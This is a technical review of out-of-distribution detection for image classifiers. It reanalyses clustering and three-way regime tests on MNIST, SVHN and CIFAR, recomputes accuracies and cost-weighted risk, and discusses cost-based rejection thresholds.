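The clustering results look very different from the two-way results in the same paper. The table compares the two sets of results for MNIST and SVHN, with the 95% threshold set on MNIST.

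| Estimator | AUROC | SVHN rejected at the 95% threshold | SVHN in the ID cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBP | 96.0% | 80.5% | 100% |
| VBOE | 99.5% | 98.1% | 65.9% |
| SDE-Net | 99.5% | 97.8% | 7.9% |
| OE | 97.5% | 92.1% | 100% |
| WOODS | 98.0% | 94.2% | 13.1% |
| ABNN | 99.4% | 98.3% | 65.5% |

OE gives house numbers higher uncertainty than handwriting in 97.5% of random pairs, yet clustering puts every house number in the same cluster as the handwriting. WOODS has a lower AUROC than ABNN but keeps far more house numbers out of the in-distribution cluster.

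This is probably because k-means, unlike the AUROC, depends on the distances between scores, though that explanation is this report's inference. If handwriting scores are close to zero, house-number scores are only slightly higher, and photograph scores are spread over the rest of the scale, the lower boundary can easily lie above the scores for both handwriting and house numbers.

For ABNN, the 95% threshold puts 1.7% of the house numbers on the ID side, and the cluster boundary puts 65.5% there. If the two tables describe the same scores, about 64% of the house numbers lie between the two cut-offs. Their uncertainty scores are higher than those of nearly all the handwriting, but still closer to the mean of the lowest cluster than to that of the middle one. The same calculation gives about 80% for BBP and 92% for OE.

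The rows for the photographs support this explanation. For BBP and OE, the photographs are spread over all three clusters. When this happens, k-means tends to split the full-OOD group and merge the other two. For SDE-Net, nearly all the photographs are in one cluster, and few house numbers were grouped with the handwriting.

Shen and colleagues don't state whether the AUROCs and the matrices come from the same trained networks, and they removed extreme scores before clustering but not before computing the AUROCs. Neither issue seems large enough to explain the results for BBP and OE. The AUROC's standard deviation between runs was only 1.1 points for BBP and 0.4 for OE. All five runs also put essentially all the house numbers in the lowest cluster, since the average there was 9,000, the maximum possible.

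Whether OE did well therefore depends on how its scores are used. OE separates house numbers from handwriting quite well if the user can choose a threshold to suit the data. But someone who reads each score as a probability of error would probably see similar, low values for both groups. That would be a serious fault if OE misclassifies many house numbers, but Shen and colleagues do not report how many.

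### Cats and dogs, tigers and wolves

The second experiment uses 100 images each of cats and dogs (ID), tigers and wolves (semi-OOD) and other CIFAR images (full-OOD). Every ID image again fell in the lowest cluster.

| Estimator | Semi-OOD, lowest | Semi-OOD, middle | Semi-OOD, highest | Full-OOD, lowest | Full-OOD, middle | Full-OOD, highest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBP | 5 | **37** | 58 | 0 | 84 | **16** | 51.0% |
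| VBOE | 5 | **95** | 0 | 0 | 44 | **56** | 83.7% |
| SDE-Net | 3 | **82** | 15 | 0 | 46 | **54** | 78.7% |
| OE | 10 | **90** | 0 | 0 | 38 | **62** | 84.0% |
| WOODS | 4 | **96** | 0 | 0 | 0 | **100** | 98.7% |
| ABNN | 9 | **91** | 0 | 0 | 32 | **68** | 86.3% |

SDE-Net's accuracy of 78.7% is calculated from its matrix, in which 236 of the 300 images are grouped correctly. Shen and colleagues printed 68.7% in their 2023 preprint, which is probably a typing error. SDE-Net ranks fifth with either figure.

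All six estimators did better than in the first experiment, and OE improved by 42 points. This is surprising because tigers look much more like cats than house numbers look like handwriting. No full-OOD images fell in the ID cluster for any estimator, whereas 4,104 photographs fell there for OE in the first experiment.

The number of classes may be part of the reason, although this is also an inference. An image with a top probability of 0.75 is halfway up the uncertainty scale for two classes, but only 28% of the way up for ten. The same moderate doubt could therefore put a tiger near the middle of the range but leave a house number much closer to the handwriting.

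BBP is the exception to the good results, because it ranked many tigers and wolves above the unrelated images.

### The price of WOODS's near-perfect result

WOODS made only four errors in the second experiment, all of them tigers or wolves placed in the ID cluster. But Shen and colleagues report that it classified just 64.7% of its training images correctly, compared with 92.5% for ABNN and about 50% for guessing between cats and dogs. They suggest that separating the groups may come at the expense of WOODS's predictive ability.

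WOODS and ABNN both put all 100 ordinary inputs, the cats and dogs, in the lowest cluster, so a system using either estimator would answer all 100 without warning the user. If they were as accurate as in training, about 35 of those answers would be wrong with WOODS and 7 or 8 with ABNN, a difference a user would notice. Accuracy on new images could well be lower.

The clustering test can't detect this loss of accuracy because it never compares predictions with the correct labels. A network could in principle pass perfectly while labelling every image at random, as long as its confidence was 0.9 for cats and dogs, 0.7 for tigers and wolves, and 0.5 for unrelated images. Every matrix therefore needs a classification accuracy beside it. For the cat and dog task, Shen and colleagues report accuracy only for WOODS and ABNN, so it is unclear whether OE or VBOE also lost accuracy.

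WOODS doesn't always show this loss. In the two-way tests, it classified 99.3% of MNIST digits correctly, close to ABNN's 99.5%. With SVHN as the training task, it reached 94.3%, compared with 95.3% for ABNN.

WOODS has the highest average clustering accuracy over the two experiments, at 82.1% compared with 77.2% for ABNN, but Shen and colleagues say that ABNN has the best overall results. WOODS classifies cats and dogs poorly, which is a good reason to prefer ABNN in that experiment, but the clustering metric doesn't measure classification accuracy.

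### What the histograms showed

Shen and colleagues judged the density histograms and ordered plots by eye, treating wider separation as better. They write that in the first experiment BBP, VBOE and OE assigned too little uncertainty to house numbers and SDE-Net assigned too much, which agrees with the matrices.

Their more favourable comments are harder to reconcile with the counts. They exempt ABNN from the criticism that uncertainty on house numbers is too low, although its ID cluster contains 5,894 house numbers, nearly as many as VBOE's 5,929. They also write that WOODS separates the three groups well, although its middle cluster contains most of the house numbers and most of the photographs. Both comments could still be right if the plots show differences within a cluster. For example, if most of WOODS's house numbers had an uncertainty of about 0.3 and most of its photographs about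 0.4, the histogram would have two peaks even with both groups in the same cluster.

The plots also show differences between the estimators on ID images, where all six do equally well in the matrices. Shen and colleagues say WOODS's uncertainty on ID images was too high in both experiments. That is a fair criticism for MNIST, where WOODS is nearly always right. For cats and dogs, a classifier with 64.7% accuracy should have an average uncertainty of about 0.35, which is high on a scale that ends at 0.5. WOODS's high uncertainty there may correctly reflect a poor classifier.

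In the second experiment, BBP and SDE-Net mixed the semi-OOD and full-OOD images, while VBOE and OE partly separated them. Shen and colleagues also see some mixing for ABNN, but conclude that it handles the different levels of uncertainty better than the other models. ABNN's middle cluster contained 32 full-OOD images and that of WOODS contained none, so this conclusion can't refer to separation alone.

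### How the outliers change the result

Shen and colleagues were surprised that OE assigned so little uncertainty to images of house numbers. They attribute this to the noisy MNIST images it was trained on. They write that OE's plots would look like SDE-Net's if it were trained with real OOD images or stronger noise.

OE's house numbers could therefore move from the lowest cluster to the highest without any change to the method. If its matrix became identical to SDE-Net's, its accuracy would rise from 42.2% to 67.7%, mostly because more photographs would be in the correct cluster. Only 3.6% of the house numbers would be. Shen and colleagues published no matrices for other outliers, so the ranking of the six estimators holds only for the noise they used. With that same noise, SDE-Net put most house numbers in the highest cluster and OE put them all in the lowest, so the effect of a set of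 outliers also depends on the method.

They did change ABNN's outliers in a two-way test of MNIST against SVHN, along with other parts of the method:

| Version of ABNN | AUROC | SVHN rejected at the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with noisy MNIST as outliers | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 as outliers | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| No outliers | 97.6% | 91.7% |
| No separate attachments | 97.0% | 91.6% |
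| Random labels for outliers | 94.2% | 55.9% |
| Divergence on outliers minimised instead of maximised | 98.9% | 96.1% |

Both the outliers and the attachments help, which supports ABNN's design as a two-way detector. The results don't show what produces intermediate scores, because Shen and colleagues didn't run the clustering test on any of these variants. For instance, the version trained on CIFAR-10 could reject every house number by giving them all uncertainty scores as high as those it gives frogs.

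### Separating semi-OOD from full-OOD

Neither experiment has a published AUROC for semi-OOD against full-OOD images, but the matrices set limits on it. If a semi-OOD image and a full-OOD image are in different clusters, we know which has the higher uncertainty score, because the clusters are intervals on the uncertainty scale. If they are in the same cluster, either could have the higher score. Counting all same-cluster pairs as wrongly ordered gives a lower limit for the AUROC, and counting them all as correctly ordered gives an upper limit.

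For ABNN in the first experiment, the photograph is in a higher cluster than the house number in 80.5% of pairs and in the same cluster in 14.7%, so the AUROC must be between 0.80 and 0.95. The limits below are this report's own calculations, which treat each averaged matrix as if it came from a single run.

| Estimator | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Tigers and wolves vs other images |
|---|---|---|
| BBP | 0.57–1.00 | 0.11–0.51 |
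| VBOE | 0.68–0.93 | 0.58–1.00 |
| SDE-Net | 0.11–1.00 | 0.47–0.93 |
| OE | 0.54–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |
| WOODS | 0.21–0.97 | 1.00 |
| ABNN | 0.80–0.95 | 0.71–1.00 |

These limits support ABNN better than its lead in accuracy does. In the first experiment, its lower limit is well above the other estimators', so it certainly separates house numbers from photographs at least a fair amount. In the second, only WOODS has a higher lower limit.

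Still, the ranges overlap too much to prove that ABNN ranks these groups best. In the first experiment, SDE-Net's ranking could be anywhere from almost completely reversed to almost perfect, because most of the house numbers and photographs fall in its highest cluster. If the photographs score slightly higher than the house numbers within that cluster, SDE-Net could separate all three regimes well with better-placed cut-offs. The sorted scores, which the experiment already produced, would show whether they do.

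### Limits of the comparison

Small differences in accuracy, such as ABNN's 0.4-point lead over SDE-Net in the first experiment, are hard to interpret without a measure of the variation between runs. With 9,000 images per group, the choice of images adds little uncertainty, but the random initialization and the cluster boundaries also differ from run to run. In the two-way tests, the variation between runs was sometimes large. At the 95% threshold, the share of house numbers that ABNN rejected had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs, and 20.4 points in the version with random outlier labels.

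The small number of images is also a problem in the second experiment. ABNN got 7 more images right than OE and 8 more than VBOE. If the unfamiliar images were a random sample, the standard error of ABNN's accuracy would be about 1.8 points, while its lead over OE is 2.3 points. The comparison would be somewhat more precise than this if all the estimators used the same images. A larger test was possible, since CIFAR-100 contains 1,200 images of tigers and wolves, and CIFAR-10 contains far more cats, dogs and unrelated images.

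The perfect ID rows don't show whether an estimator is more uncertain about the handwritten digits it misclassifies. Shen and colleagues tested this separately, using the AUROC for distinguishing incorrect from correct predictions on MNIST. ABNN scored highest with 98.4%, followed by WOODS with 97.0%, SDE-Net with 96.8%, BBP with 96.5%, OE with 96.2% and VBOE with 94.6%. BBP was better than VBOE at distinguishing errors from correct predictions, although VBOE did much better in both clustering experiments. The difference may be due to chance, because BBP's standard deviation was 2.1 points and a classifier with 99.5% accuracy makes only about 50 errors on the MNIST test set.

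The tables contain a second apparent error besides SDE-Net's accuracy. Shen and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 97.2% in one table and 99.5% in another for the same ABNN setting, while all the other figures agree. Detection accuracy usually means the best accuracy that any single threshold achieves with equal weight on both groups. Under that definition, 99.5% would require ABNN to reject at least 99% of house numbers at the 95% threshold. It reportedly rejects 98.3%, so 97.2% is more plausible. Neither error affects the clustering matrices.

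Searches by title and topic, which were not exhaustive, found no replication of the clustering test and no later paper that uses it. The closest later work, Raina and Schmah's *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), compares scores rather than estimators. It tested five Bayesian and four deterministic scores on classifiers of MNIST and CIFAR-10. With at most 5,000 training images, the Bayesian scores did better than the corresponding deterministic ones. Some of the Bayesian scores use the expected logits of a Bayesian network, whereas Shen and colleagues used only the maximum softmax probability. BBP's poor results in the clustering test may therefore be due as much to that score, or to the amount of training data, as to Bayesian networks.

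## Learned cut-offs and unequal costs

K-means sets its boundaries without using the images' regime labels, and the resulting accuracy weights all errors equally. In October 2025, a group led by Ningkang Peng instead trained a classifier to assign the regimes and evaluated it by normalized semantic risk (nSR), which penalizes dangerous errors more than harmless ones.

The ID images come from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the near-OOD images from CIFAR-10 and the far-OOD images from SVHN. The near-OOD images therefore show new classes rather than familiar classes in a new style, which matters for the costs.

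### Three numbers for each image

A 34-layer residual network turns each image into a list of features $z$. Each class has a prototype, a point $\mu_k$ that represents it among the features. Peng's group then measures three things, which they call conformity, novelty and ambiguity. In outline, with $d$ for distance and $T$ for the training set as a whole, they are

$$S_{\text{conf}} = d(z, T), \qquad S_{\text{novel}} = \min_k d(z, \mu_k), \qquad S_{\text{ambig}} = \frac{d_{(1)}}{d_{(2)}}$$

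where $d_{(1)}$ and $d_{(2)}$ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest prototypes. The ratio is close to 0 for an image that clearly belongs to one class and close to 1 for an image midway between two.

None of these numbers is enough on its own. Suppose a clear picture of an oak lies 0.5 from the oak prototype and 4.0 from the maple prototype, a ratio of about 0.13. A picture of a tree that could be either lies 2.0 and 2.1 away, a ratio of 0.95. A picture of a house number lies 9.0 and 9.3 from its two nearest prototypes, a ratio of 0.97. The ratio hardly distinguishes the ambiguous tree from the house number, but the distance to the nearest prototype does.

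LightGBM then assigns the regime from the three numbers. It builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree can split on each number separately, so the classifier isn't limited to two thresholds on one scale. The Dirty-MNIST procedure similarly used feature density and entropy in sequence.

The network's training also uses the hierarchy of CIFAR-100, which groups oaks and maples under trees. This is meant to place related classes close together, so that a near-OOD image lands near a familiar family of classes. The hierarchy had little effect on the angles between prototypes, which averaged 48.86° within a family and 49.85° between families. PALM, an earlier method that gives each class several prototypes, had a larger gap without using the hierarchy, with 68.64° within a family and 71.07° between families. The new network's prototypes were all closer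 together, so something other than how the families are arranged may explain its results.

### The labels behind the cut-offs

A trained classifier needs examples of all three regimes, and the choice of examples affects how fair a comparison with k-means is. If LightGBM was trained on other images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it could learn how the network responds to those two datasets in particular. Its success would then be little evidence that it works on a fourth dataset. Training on artificial outliers would make the comparison much more informative. Peng's group doesn't specify which OOD images they used for training.

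Two papers are stricter about this. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) uses the near-OOD and far-OOD test images only for the final evaluation, so they can't influence the settings or the choice of score. *SABRE* (2026), a method for choosing among OOD detectors, uses labelled calibration examples but keeps them separate from the test images.

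*SABRE* also shows how much labels can help. On images of bowel tissue, weighting the detectors by their reliability on labelled calibration examples raised performance by 10.1 points over an unweighted combination. Detectors picked at random and weighted the same way did as well as those the method selected, so the gain came from the labelled examples. Labels could also explain part of the gap between LightGBM and k-means.

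### How nSR prices an error

Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of images from regime $i$ that the classifier assigns to regime $j$, and $C_{ij}$ the cost of that error, with no cost for a correct assignment. Taking a near-OOD image as ID costs 5, and taking a far-OOD image as ID costs 6. The denominator is the cost of calling everything ID:

$$\mathrm{nSR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, n_{ij}}{5\,n_{\text{near}} + 6\,n_{\text{far}}}$$

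A perfect classifier scores 0, and one that accepts every input scores 1. Suppose each group has 100 images, and the only errors are 20 near-OOD and 10 far-OOD images classified as ID. The cost is 100 + 60 = 160 out of a possible 1,100, so the nSR is 0.15.

The two main costs, 5 and 6, are open to question because classifying CIFAR-10 photographs has no real consequences from which to derive them. The small difference between them is defensible, since every accepted OOD image gets a wrong label. But one could also argue for the reverse order, because a user will notice that a house number labelled "oak" is wrong, while a plausible wrong label for an animal may go unnoticed.

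The choice of denominator also makes cautious classifiers look better. A classifier that called every image near-OOD would avoid both of the large costs without using any information from the images. With groups of equal size and a cost of 1 for each of its errors, its nSR would be 2/11, or 0.18. Its score would exceed 0.33 only if the costs of taking an ID image and a far-OOD image as near-OOD added up to more than about 3.6. These figures are this report's own calculations. An nSR therefore means little unless it is reported with all six costs and the scores of such trivial classifiers.

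Varying the costs would show whether a ranking depends on them. *Strength Is Not Value* (2026) tests measures for finding errors in databases and varies the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm from 0.1 to 10. Its conclusions held throughout that range, and the best measure found a cost-optimal candidate in 51.67% of runs at every ratio. A similar table for nSR would need more than one ratio, because there are six kinds of error, but it would be easy to compute from the confusion matrices.

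### Results on CIFAR-100

Peng's group also reports *macro F1*, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three regimes. It doesn't account for some errors being worse than others. Random guessing among three equal-sized groups would give a macro F1 of 0.33.

Using features from seven networks, they compare three ways of assigning inputs to regimes: k-means, the learned classifier and an "oracle". The oracle uses the test labels, which no deployed system would have, to choose the best possible cut-offs. Its performance is therefore an upper bound for methods that use a single score.

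| Features | K-means, macro F1 | Learned, macro F1 | Oracle, macro F1 | K-means, nSR | Learned, nSR | Oracle, nSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| SSD+ | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| KNN+ | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| CIDER | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| NPOS | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
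| PALM | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Peng's network | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

K-means is close to random guessing everywhere, with a macro F1 between 0.22 and 0.38. For NPOS, its F1 on far-OOD images is 0.00. The oracle reaches a macro F1 of 0.58 with the features of Peng's network, so those features contain a good deal of information that k-means does not use. Poorly placed boundaries cause a large part of k-means' errors, as they probably did for BBP and OE in the clustering test.

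In the table from Peng's group, the learned classifier on their own network has the highest macro F1 and the lowest nSR of the methods that a user could deploy. The group also makes a stronger claim, that three numbers surpass the ceiling of single-score methods, but the table supports this on both measures only for CSI. With SSD+ and KNN+, the learned classifier has a better macro F1 than the oracle but a worse nSR, and with the other four networks, including the group's own, the oracle is better on both.

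Even there, the groups are poorly separated, with F1 scores of 0.50 for ID, 0.64 for near-OOD and 0.45 for far-OOD. The low far-OOD score is surprising because the same approach almost perfectly separates CIFAR-100 from SVHN in a two-way test, with an AUROC of 99.56%. Most of the errors involving SVHN are therefore probably confusion with CIFAR-10, the only pair of groups that ordinary benchmarks don't compare.

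**What each number adds.** Peng's group repeated the test with fewer of the three numbers:

| Numbers used | nSR | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.3695 | 0.4822 |
| Novelty | 0.3298 | 0.3885 |
| Ambiguity | 0.3598 | 0.4078 |
| Conformity and novelty | 0.3273 | 0.5300 |
| Conformity and ambiguity | 0.3483 | 0.5050 |
| Novelty and ambiguity | 0.3365 | 0.4639 |
| All three | 0.3268 | 0.5304 |

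Ambiguity adds almost nothing once novelty and conformity are present. Adding conformity to novelty raises macro F1 from 0.39 to 0.53 but barely changes nSR. A user who looked only at nSR would conclude that one number is nearly as good as three, although the classifier sorts the regimes much worse with only one. With PALM's features, conformity alone had a better nSR than all three numbers together (0.4083 against 0.4265, where lower is better).

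With the learned classifier, replacing PALM's features with the new network's reduced the number of near-OOD images misclassified as ID by 31%, from 4,041 to 2,778. Training the new network without its hierarchical loss raised its nSR from 0.3268 to 0.4265. All the figures for that version match PALM's exactly, so the ablation and the comparison with PALM appear to be the same experiment and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

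**Other datasets.** Across 20 pairs of near-OOD and far-OOD datasets, the new network had a lower nSR than PALM in 17. Two of the three exceptions used Places365, a collection of scenes, as the far dataset. The new network's nSR ranged from 0.29 to 0.56 across pairs, while the two networks differed by about 0.06 on average, so the choice of datasets mattered more than the choice of network. For CIFAR-10 with SVHN, the table of pairs gives 0.36, but the main results give 0.33. If the same setting can vary by 0.03, the smallest differences in the ablation can't be interpreted. Versions of LSUN, another collection of scenes, serve as both near and far datasets, which is further evidence that those labels are imprecise.

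The clustering test of Shen and colleagues is two years older than the work of Peng's group, which presents the three-way task as new. That claim may be right if the task means treating ID, near-OOD and far-OOD as three answers to a single question. Peng's group added a learned assignment of inputs to regimes and a penalty for each error.

### The MNIST matrices at these prices

The same penalties can be applied to the matrices of Shen and colleagues, with semi-OOD replacing near-OOD and full-OOD replacing far-OOD. The calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own unless a source is named. With 9,000 images per group, labelling every image ID gives a total penalty of 9,000 × 5 + 9,000 × 6 = 99,000.

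ABNN put 5,894 house numbers and 1,253 photographs in the ID cluster, at a cost of 29,470 + 7,518 = 36,988. SDE-Net put 713 house numbers and 9 photographs there, at a cost of 3,619. The third column below gives the cost of these errors alone, and the fourth adds every other error at a cost of 1 each.

| Estimator | Cost of accepted OOD images | nSR from these alone | nSR with other errors at 1 | Accuracy |
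|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBP | 68,100 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 42.4% |
| VBOE | 40,931 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 60.7% |
| SDE-Net | 3,619 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 67.7% |
| OE | 69,624 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 42.2% |
| WOODS | 7,943 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 65.5% |
| ABNN | 36,988 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 68.1% |

ABNN falls from first place to third, and SDE-Net now ranks first. With these penalties, ABNN does worse than a system that attaches a notice to every image regardless of its content, which would score 0.18.

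The order depends on what the other errors cost. Let $a$ be the cost of rejecting a house number as full-OOD, and $b$ the cost of treating a photograph as semi-OOD. SDE-Net made the first error 7,967 times and ABNN never did. ABNN made the second 1,457 times and SDE-Net 19 times. SDE-Net is therefore cheaper when

$$3{,}619 + 7{,}967a + 19b < 36{,}988 + 1{,}457b$$

or $a < 4.19 + 0.18b$. If treating a photograph as semi-OOD were free, ABNN would win once a rejected house number cost more than about 4.2. At $b = 3$ the figure is about 4.7.

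ABNN also has to beat WOODS, which put most of the photographs in the middle cluster. ABNN beats WOODS only if $b$ exceeds about 4.6, and at that value $a$ must exceed 5.0 for ABNN to beat SDE-Net as well. So ABNN comes first only when rejecting a house number is at least as bad as reading it without a notice, and giving a photograph of a frog a notice is nearly as bad as giving it none.

### When a rejection is that expensive

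The cost of 5 suits near-OOD inputs, for which every answer is wrong, but the model may read a house number correctly. If a wrong answer costs 6 whatever the image, accepting a house number without a notice costs 6 times the share of house numbers that the model misreads. A cost of 5 would imply that the model reads only one house number in six correctly.

With 70% accuracy on house numbers, the expected cost of accepting one is 1.8, and ABNN beats SDE-Net once a rejection costs more than about 2.1. With 90% accuracy, the break-even cost falls to 1.3, or 22% of the cost of a wrong answer. Both break-even costs leave $b$ at zero and assume that the misread digits are spread evenly over the clusters. The models' accuracy on house numbers is unpublished, so it is unclear which case applies.

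The harm a rejection does also depends on how the rejected input is handled. If a clerk types in the rejected digits within seconds, the rejection does little harm compared with a wrong payment. But when a sorting machine has no clerk behind it, a rejected parcel may be as late as a misdirected one, which makes the two errors about equally harmful.

When human review capacity is limited, a needless rejection can keep a more dangerous input from being reviewed, even if each review takes little time. *CHILD* (2026), a method for detecting OOD inputs in clinics, lets physicians review at most a fixed percentage of the images in a stream. SDE-Net would have sent 89% of the house numbers for review.

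Cautious cut-offs can send most cases to human review. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system that inspects industrial surfaces, decides without review only when its confidence is at least 0.90 and its best class leads by at least 0.10. On the test images, this rule caught both of the classifier's errors but sent 87.78% of cases to review. The published percentages imply 237 reviews among 270 images, or more than 100 per error. Both errors were among the 14 images with confidence below 0.60, so a cut-off of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews. Nobody could have known that before the test, but labelled validation images might have suggested a less cautious cut-off.

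In other settings, rejecting a familiar class in an unfamiliar form is correct. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes of form hide or distort the visual cues needed for a clinical decision. The system should then discard its prediction, even though the image belongs to a known class. For such images $a$ would be close to zero, and SDE-Net's behaviour would be an advantage.

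An average cost can also understate rare, serious errors. *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vasiliuk, 2025) argues that a single OOD incident can destroy trust in a model, and proposes using the expected maximum risk over a limited number of inputs. In the published matrices, ABNN accepts 13.9% of photographs as handwriting and SDE-Net accepts 0.1%. Over 100 photographs, ABNN would almost certainly accept at least one, while SDE-Net would have about a 10% chance.

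### Moving the lower cut-off

The costs above depend on the k-means boundaries as much as on the estimators, and a user can choose different ones. Labelled ID images are enough to set a better lower cut-off, for example at the value that accepts 95% of them. Shen and colleagues report how many house numbers each estimator rejects at that threshold, so we can estimate the effect of moving only the lower boundary there.

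| Estimator | Accuracy with k-means boundaries | Estimated accuracy with the 95% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| BBP | 42.4% | 67.6% |
| VBOE | 60.7% | 80.4% |
| SDE-Net | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| OE | 42.2% | 71.2% |
| WOODS | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| ABNN | 68.1% | 87.7% |

For ABNN, 98.3% of the house numbers lie above the new cut-off and none lie above the upper boundary. About 8,847 would therefore fall in the middle group, compared with 3,106 under k-means, but 5% of the handwriting would get a needless notice. The new cut-off would barely help SDE-Net, because most of its house numbers lie above the upper boundary.

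ABNN would probably now do better under unequal costs too. If every error other than acceptance has a cost of 1, SDE-Net's nSR would be about 0.10. ABNN's would be between 0.04 and 0.10, and lower than SDE-Net's unless about 1,100 or more of the 1,253 photographs in ABNN's lowest cluster stayed below the new cut-off.

These estimates assume that the two-way results and the trimmed matrices describe the same scores. SDE-Net might also improve a great deal with a higher upper cut-off, but finding one would require labelled semi-OOD and full-OOD images, or the original scores. Still, moving one boundary raises ABNN's accuracy by almost 20 points, far more than its 0.4-point gap with SDE-Net in the published comparison.

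### From costs to cut-offs

If the costs are known, they can determine the cut-offs directly. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives the rule for a yes-or-no classifier with a human reviewer. The system should refer a case when the probability of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of review, including the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes.

With costs of 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, a negative answer goes to a person if its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.01, and a positive answer does if its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.333. Clustering the scores would not find these thresholds, because they depend on these costs rather than on how the scores are spaced.

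The same reasoning applies to three regimes. Suppose a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.6 for ID, 0.3 for semi-OOD and 0.1 for full-OOD. If treating a semi-OOD image as ID has a cost of 5 and treating a full-OOD image as ID has a cost of 6, then treating this image as ID has an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.1. Treating it as semi-OOD means attaching a notice. If attaching one to an ID image or to a full-OOD image, such as a frog, has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. Attaching the notice is therefore the better decision, although the image is twice as likely to be ID as semi-OOD.

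This only works if the probabilities are accurate. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) uses one measure to test whether a score ranks risky inputs above safe ones, and another to test whether its probabilities match observed frequencies. The paper also cites an older result, Chow's rule, which is to reject an input when even the best answer has a higher expected cost than rejection. If all wrong answers cost the same, the best score is the probability of error, or one minus the largest class probability. This supports the score in the clustering test, provided the network's probabilities are reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

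### Other tests from 2026

Most cost-based tests still have two groups. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) writes OOD detection as minimising

$$c_1\,\mathrm{FPR} + c_2\,(1 - \mathrm{TPR})$$

where FPR is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags and TPR the share of OOD inputs that it flags. New classes, corruptions and changes of domain all count as the same kind of OOD input, so the formula gives no credit for a separate response to house numbers.

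Other papers also use three outcomes, but their middle outcome differs from semi-OOD. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds to accept a case, reject it or send it for human review, for instance when deciding whether two records describe the same person. It shows the best accuracy available for each amount of human work, so the user doesn't have to assign a numerical penalty to errors. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026), the model learns from labelled examples to answer "insufficient evidence" as well as yes or no. In both papers, the middle outcome means the answer is doubtful, whereas a semi-OOD input may have an answer that is unfamiliar but quite certain.

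Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Halt the Hallucination*, come closer to distinguishing form from content by separating faults in the signal from unfamiliar meanings. They arrange the checks in a cascade so the system can reject some inputs early.

The most developed of the new measures concerns correct answers. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each image two scores, one for whether it is ID and one for whether its predicted label is right. The system accepts the image only if both pass their thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted images that are ID and correctly classified, and recall is the share of all ID images that are accepted and correct. Their measure, DS-F1, is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves:

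$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}}} \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, and the system accepts 850, of which 750 are ID and correctly classified. Its precision is 0.88, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.81. Because DS-F1 uses the thresholds that give the best score on the evaluation data, it is an upper bound, much like the oracle from Peng's group.

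DS-F1 can provide a single ranking when separate tests rank classifiers differently. Li and colleagues trained two classifiers on CIFAR-100, one with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. The CutMix version was better at detecting MNIST digits as OOD but worse at flagging its own errors on CIFAR-100, and the ordinary version scored better on DS-F1. Adding a specialised OOD score to the maximum softmax probability clearly helped with far-OOD images but helped only slightly with near-OOD ones.

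However, DS-F1 counts accepting any OOD image as an error. If SVHN were the OOD set for a digit model, DS-F1 would penalise the model as heavily for accepting a house number it read correctly as for accepting an image of a frog and labelling it "7".
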